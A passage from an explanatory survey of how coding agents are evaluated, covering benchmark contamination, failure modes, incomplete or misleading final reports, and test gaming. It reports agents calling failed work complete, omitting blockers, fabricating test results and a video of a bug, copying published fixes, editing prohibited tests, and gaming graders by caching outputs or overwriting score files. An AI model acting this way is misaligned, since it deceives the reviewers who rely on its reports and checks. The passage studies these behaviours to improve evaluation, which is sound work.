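|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the issue alone hardly affected the scores, while new names had the largest effect of any single change. For the two models whose actions the paper breaks down, more than 80% of the extra steps went into finding and understanding code. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

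A disguise might also make a project harder to understand, even for a reader who had never seen it. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks, so a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five, which chance could hide. The token counts are stronger evidence. The disguise increased input tokens by 22% on the new tasks and by 255% on Verified, so the model had relied much more on familiarity with the older tasks.

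Knowing Django well differs from remembering a particular fix, and it helps anyone who works on Django. It doesn't help a company with private code, so the scores on disguised projects are probably the better guide for such a company.

An agent with web access can look up a task's original fix instead of remembering it. In the MemDev-Bench study, Chen and colleagues also ran their agent on all 344 Verified tasks without any memory system. With open web access it resolved 93.3%, often by retrieving the original fix. When the prompt prohibited searching for solutions and the harness blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, it resolved 73.2%. Losing legitimate searches could explain a small part of the 20-point difference, but the 93.3% score is weak evidence of the agent's ability to repair code.

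On SWE-bench Pro, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. Dan and colleagues found that only 237 of those results held up when GitHub was blocked. The model could therefore have solved about two-thirds of these tasks without copying, so a copied answer doesn't prove that the model was unable to solve the task. The project folder can also contain the answers if it includes the later history of the code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied fixes from commit histories.

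The revised benchmark removes that history and lets the agent connect only to the model. It also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, so changes the agent made elsewhere on the machine don't count. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a less restrictive rule, under which agents may use the internet but score zero if they consult a source that contains the solution. This rule is closer to how people work, but enforcing it requires detecting every violation. Neither rule prevents a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

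### Describing a repair experiment

Two experiments on the same benchmark can set quite different tasks. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, propose describing each one in six parts:

- **Environment:** the code, installed software and network rules, including files that the agent may not read.
- **Initial input:** what the model receives before its first action.
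- **Localisation:** whether someone supplies the location of the fault, a tool estimates it, or the agent finds it.
- **Allowed actions:** the tools and commands available to the agent.
- **Feedback:** what each action returns, such as test results.
- **Final check:** the tests or human review that decide the result.

The model, budget, patch selection method and other settings are recorded separately. A test can belong to more than one category. A test file may be in the environment even if the agent can't read it. A test that returns results during the repair is feedback, even if it later helps decide the score.

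The scheme helps to explain the near tie on Defects4J between ChatRepair, with 162 fixes, and RepairAgent, with 164.

| | ChatRepair | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Defects4J projects, 337 bugs | Defects4J projects, 835 bugs |
| Initial input | The faulty function and information about the failure | Instructions and a list of tools |
| Localisation | Exact location, supplied at the start | Exact location, returned by a tool |
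| Allowed actions | Proposing a patch | Reading, searching, editing and testing with 14 tools |
| Feedback | Compilation and test failures from earlier patches | The result of every tool call |
| Final check | Project tests, then an assessment of correctness | Project tests, then an assessment of correctness |
| Budget | 200 attempts for one-line bugs, 100 for single functions | 40 cycles, with an average of 117 patches |

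ChatRepair fixed 48% of the bugs it attempted and RepairAgent fixed 20%, but comparing these shares is no fairer than comparing the counts. ChatRepair's settings cover only bugs within one line or one function, while RepairAgent's 835 bugs include some that spread over several functions or files. A proper comparison would run both systems on the same bugs with the same budget. It would show which complete system did better, but not whether RepairAgent's tools were the reason. Testing that would require changing only the tools.

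Dai and colleagues classify RepairAgent as finding the fault on its own, which is misleading because its default tool returns the exact lines to change. Such a description is only as reliable as the reading of the original paper. Details are also missing from some papers. Dai and colleagues examined ten experiments, and in six they could not tell whether the system could read any file in the project. Four gave no common limit on resources. The ten were chosen for variety, so these counts don't show how common such gaps are in general.

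### A checklist for reading a resolve rate

1. Which tasks did the agent attempt, and in which version of the benchmark? Scores on the original and revised SWE-bench Pro are not comparable.
2. What did the agent know at the start? An exact location or a failing test removes much of the work.
3. Could it reach the web, the project's later history or the hidden tests? A technical block is better evidence than an instruction not to look.
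4. Did the tasks exist before the model's training data ended? If so, look for a result on newer tasks or private code.
5. Has anyone audited the tests, both for wrong patches that pass and for correct patches that fail?
6. How many attempts did each task get, who or what chose the final patch, and what was the budget?
7. Is the difference between two agents larger than the variation between repeated runs and the likely number of grading errors?
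8. Did anyone who maintains the code review the patches? Without that, "resolved" means only that the tests passed.

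## How agents fail and how the failure shows

The best agents now seldom fail on ordinary repair tasks. Dan and colleagues report that these agents resolve up to 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Recent evidence about failure therefore comes mostly from weaker models, or from longer jobs with less complete instructions. Weaker models often go wrong before writing a patch. Stronger ones usually find the right code but leave part of the work undone, and often report that it is finished.

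### Reaching the wrong code

On SWE-bench Verified, 35–40% of failed runs never located the right file, according to *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025). These runs lasted about as long as failed runs that did find it, so run length doesn't help to identify them. During a live run, there is also no reference fix to check against. A better sign that the agent is editing the wrong file is a reproduction test that fails with a stack trace that doesn't include that file.

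*Coherence Collapse* (2026) sorts failed SWE-agent runs by the earliest stage at which the agent covered less than half of what it needed:

- **Search:** it opened fewer than half of the relevant files.
- **Read:** it opened enough files but read fewer than half of the relevant functions.
- **Edit target:** it read the right code but edited fewer than half of the right places.
- **Edit quality:** it got through all of these stages and still wrote a wrong patch.

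For five models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families, 64–69% of failures were in the last group. The threshold is lenient because an agent that edits only one of two necessary functions still counts as having reached the right code, even if the missing edit is the only reason it failed. The analysis also excludes runs that ended before producing a readable observation or edit, so it misses some of the earliest failures of weak models.

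Fan and colleagues found that the stage at which agents usually fail depends on the model. Nemotron-3 30B failed to find the right file in more than half of its unresolved runs, while Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral usually reached the correct lines but wrote a wrong patch. When Mistral had only a shell, the share of its failures that began with the wrong file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. Dedicated file tools are therefore a tested remedy for picking the wrong file, at least for a model that depends on them. The embedding search that Bellam tested is another remedy for small models.

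Finding the relevant code is still the largest problem in big systems. *LoLBench* (2026) asks agents to add new functionality to large software systems. Averaged over 28 agents, a larger share of failures was attributed to localisation than to any other phase. Agents typically missed context in other modules. The harness also mattered, as the same four models had more localisation failures in Codex and mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code.

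An agent can also fail before localisation, by not noticing the bug. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in interactive software by using it in a browser. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks. Every agent kept existing features working in at least 97.5% of tasks, so nearly all the failures came from missing the bug.

### Failed edits, missing edits and lost context

Repeated failed edits are easy to see in a trajectory, because the same kind of command keeps producing the same error. The SWE-agent study of 2024 attributed 23.4% of GPT-4's failures to them, compared with less than 4% for the models in *RepoLaunch* (2026). Better models seem to have removed most of the problem. For the remaining cases, a harness can check each edit for syntax errors, or detect the repetition and change the plan, as PMCoder does.

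Some runs end without a successful edit, which can happen when the agent edits too soon as well as when it explores for too long. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), the agent edited too soon and never made a successful edit in 7.6% of failed runs, and it ran out of time or steps without a successful edit in 3.3%. The remedies also differed by model, with a task list helping Nemotron-3 30B and file tools helping Mistral.

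When an agent loses context, it rereads a file, undoes its own change or retries a command that failed 30 steps earlier. In *IDE-Bench*, this kind of backtracking and lost context were the most common pair of problems, occurring together in 599 failed runs (18.9%). Shortening the history is the tested remedy, mainly for agents with a small context window.

Among 1,100 failed runs of lightweight agents in *Pairing Matters* (2026), 35.1% ended in a loop without progress or an exhausted budget, and 32.9% ended with a wrong or incomplete fix. Repetition is a better reason to intervene in a run than length. Long runs fail more often because hard tasks produce long runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 trajectories in which the association between length and failure reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

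### When a run is lost

An agent's failure often becomes visible well after the mistake that caused it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) traces mistakes by restarting failed runs from intermediate steps, continuing several times from each, and estimating the chance of success from that step. If most continuations from step 20 succeed and most from step 22 fail, something the agent did between those steps caused the failure.

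The study covers 47 failed trajectories of 40 to 100 steps, on tasks that the agent solved in 25–75% of its attempts. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, or about step 21 of a 75-step run. Four runs were lost within the first five steps, and none at the last step. In 40 of the 47, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit. In the other seven, no such sign appeared, and the agent usually submitted a patch that did not resolve the issue.

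Anyone reading a failed trajectory should start from the beginning, since the last error message may be a late consequence of an early misreading. Restarting from the decisive step is appealing, but finding that step by rerunning the agent takes many extra runs and a reliable test. SWE-Search uses a model's estimates of the value of earlier states to choose which one to return to, which takes less computation but is less reliable.

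### Stopping with time left

Current models often have plenty of budget left when they fail. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of five to 15 large requests. One task is to build a Lua interpreter and then upgrade it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. For each request, the agent starts from its own earlier code and has a time limit of two to four hours.

Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed. Passing and failing attempts at the same step by the same model lasted about equally long, so spending less time does not by itself explain the failures.

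Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong, which the public tests covered with only two cases, compared with 22 in the hidden tests. Other agents saw evidence of a defect and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid number where the documentation specified 0, accepted it because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace.

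According to Zeng and colleagues, passing runs differed from failing ones mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task about encrypted connections, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run built an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failing Gemini 4 Argon run compared its program with only one existing implementation. In a migration task, two agents upgraded the same library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

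These are selected examples, but they agree with the controlled results for NanoHarness, where adding subagents that could check their work against the original program helped most. There is less reason to only give agents more time, because they seldom used the time they had.

### Partial work on jobs that need all of it

An agent can do two-thirds of the work a task requires and still complete very few tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both partial and full completion on 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for projects they know well. The team selected tasks that are difficult for current models. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

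Each task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the score if the patch fails them. For example, a patch that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60 scores 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and a patch that fails a gate scores zero.

Seven models attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%, and the other four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in every attempt on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 might therefore suit someone who can check several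 patches, and GPT-6 Astra someone who needs the first one to be right. GPT-6 Astra also took about a fifth as many steps as Opus 5.5.

These scores leave out failures in which the agent reached the limit on steps or output. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated those runs. Opus 5.5 had 27 of them and GPT-6 Astra had none. Counting the 27 as zeros could lower Opus 5.5's average by about three points and remove most of its lead.

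*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) shows a wider gap between partial and complete work. In each of its 101 assignments, an agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must collect the requirements from colleagues, documents and old messages before it writes the code. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent has eight hours and that the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

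The table sets the two leading models' partial results beside their complete ones.

| Benchmark | Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| | Attempts with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| SWE-CoWork | Fail-to-pass tests passed | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| | Assignments completed | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Multi-step SWE | Steps passed | 56.8% | 36.7% |
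| | Attempts that passed every step | 18.5% | 6.9% |

Poor communication explains part of the gap in SWE-CoWork. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that Opus 5.5 never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and obtained about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

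But communication is not the main reason agents completed so few assignments. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra every requirement at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed the same number of assignments as before. As on ProgramBench, an agent can pass a high share of tests and complete few tasks, because every test must pass for a task to count as complete. Of Opus 5.5's failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew but failed to implement correctly. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished.

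The harness would address several of these losses if it kept a checklist of requirements, with a test for each, and reran the tests before accepting the work. SWE-CoWork did not evaluate such a checklist. The evidence from its simulated company is also limited, because a language model played the colleagues and another model labelled the agents' behaviour.

Agents get similar results when they take over someone else's project. In *Take It From Here* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully delivered four of 37 requests when it had the project's full history, the best result among six combinations of model and harness. Filtering the history to the relevant parts did not help. The six combinations together made six deliveries with the filtered history and 11 with the full history, but these numbers are too small to show that filtering did harm.

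The ExpertCrowd-SWE runs date from early October 2026, and the leaders in SWE-CoWork are from the same generation of models. Newer models may finish more. On *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays without omitting a duty or taking a prohibited action, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. That benchmark covers general office work and includes no comparable programming assignments, so the result only weakly suggests that the gap can close.

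### What final reports leave out

When an agent stops early, its final message often doesn't mention the problem. Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 final reports from Multi-step SWE. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway. It cited the time limit as its reason for stopping in only 3%.

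Agents also reported unqualified success in 73% of the steps that passed, so such a report is only 1.4 times as common after success as after failure. Across all models, 65% of steps failed, as did 57% of the steps reported as unqualified successes, so the report is weak evidence that a step passed. It is stronger evidence for some models than for others. For Opus 5.5, the failure rate was 43% overall and 26% after such a report. For Grok 4.7, it was 86% and 82%.

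SWE-CoWork reports a similar rate for individual requirements. Opus 5.5 listed 826 of them as done in its handover notes, but 255 (31%) failed their tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, also found that agents claimed to have finished when their own records showed otherwise.

A report can also mislead by omission. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the report contains no statement for a reviewer to check. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A harness could also compare the report with the trajectory and list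 every command that failed and never later succeeded.

Agents may fabricate the evidence they give reviewers, as the PMCoder team found with invented test results. In a more elaborate case from 2025, described in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug and to show the bug on video. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce that result. The fabrication was discovered when the bug was reproduced by hand. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still thought the work had saved a lot of time.

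### Test gaming

An agent games a test when it makes the test pass without doing the requested work. It might edit the test, return stored answers for the test's inputs, or disable the feature under test. This definition depends on what the agent did and requires no judgement about its intentions. A careless patch that happens to pass a weak test is wrong, but it is not gaming, because it was an attempt at the work. Copying a published fix is a separate problem, because the copied patch may well be correct.

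Published rates mix these categories. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* defines its reward-hacking rate as the share of attempts that would have passed but score zero because of an integrity violation, so it leaves out attempts to cheat that failed. For its version of FrontierCode, a rule-based scanner and a model judge look for prohibited access to solutions. That rate therefore covers copied answers, and a low figure would not show that an agent does not tamper with tests.

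Impossible tasks measure test gaming more directly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that a patch could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one altered version of SWE-bench, putting the tests ahead of the written task. That rate doesn't measure how often the model would game a test when an honest solution was available, and some of the passes may come from a model treating the tests as more reliable than the text.

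For newer models, the closest evidence comes from ordinary tasks whose instructions prohibited changing existing tests. In SWE-CoWork, agents changed or deleted test code anyway in 15 of 94 such assignments (16%). In ExpertCrowd-SWE, failed gates reduced the scores of 80 runs to zero. That is 2.3% of all runs, but about 16% of runs on the 14 tasks that have gates.

Not all of those 80 runs involved gaming. A gate can also require the project's own tests to pass, and an agent may fail those tests by breaking something. The zeroed runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max would have scored nothing even without the gates, while Opus 5.5's 11 zeroed runs would have averaged 0.43. On a task about cancelling background jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero in every attempt, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

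An agent's surroundings may influence how often it cheats. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then planted an approved test hack in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. One person's test in one repository isn't conclusive, but the contrast suggests that seeing a cheat rewarded influences agents more than finding one in the code.

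Technical barriers are the best-tested remedy. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders during development and added a check for every attack that worked. One attack stored outputs and returned them when an input repeated, which made an encryption function appear to run 194 times faster, while the real solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now changes the input on every timed call. In another attack, a background process overwrote the file containing the score, so the grader now passes the score through a channel the agent cannot write to. Teams using agents can apply the same principle by rejecting any patch that changes a test without permission.

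### Failures in everyday use

Benchmark designers choose their tasks, so it is useful to compare those tasks with bugs and patches from ordinary work. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), Rondon and colleagues tested an agent on 178 bugs from the company's issue tracker, 100 reported by automated tools and 78 by people. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and attempted each bug 20 times.

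| Source of the report | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests | Bugs with a patch equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tools | 73% | 43% |
| People | 25.6% | 17.9% |

An automated report usually describes a narrow fault precisely, while a person may describe only a symptom, so a difference in results between the two is expected if understanding the problem is a large part of the job. The human-reported bugs may also be harder, since people may report the ones that tools can't detect. Many patches passed the tests but did not match the developers' fix, especially for machine-reported bugs. Both columns count a bug as a success if any of the 20 attempts succeeded, so a developer who received a single patch would have seen worse results.

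*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 22–29% of about 128,000 GitHub projects already use coding agents, and a study in which maintainers eventually merged 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code. That is well above the acceptance rate in METR's study, but METR's agents had only one attempt at each assigned task. The 83.8% also reflects the work of developers, who choose which jobs to give an agent, discard bad results before anyone else sees them, and can revise a pull request until it is acceptable.

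Rejected pull requests give some idea of how agents fail. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani et al., 2026) examined about 33,000 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers accepted documentation and build changes most often, and bug fixes and performance improvements least often. The rejected requests tended to change more code and more files, and often failed the project's automated checks. Others duplicated existing work or added unwanted features, problems that the repository's tests would not have caught.
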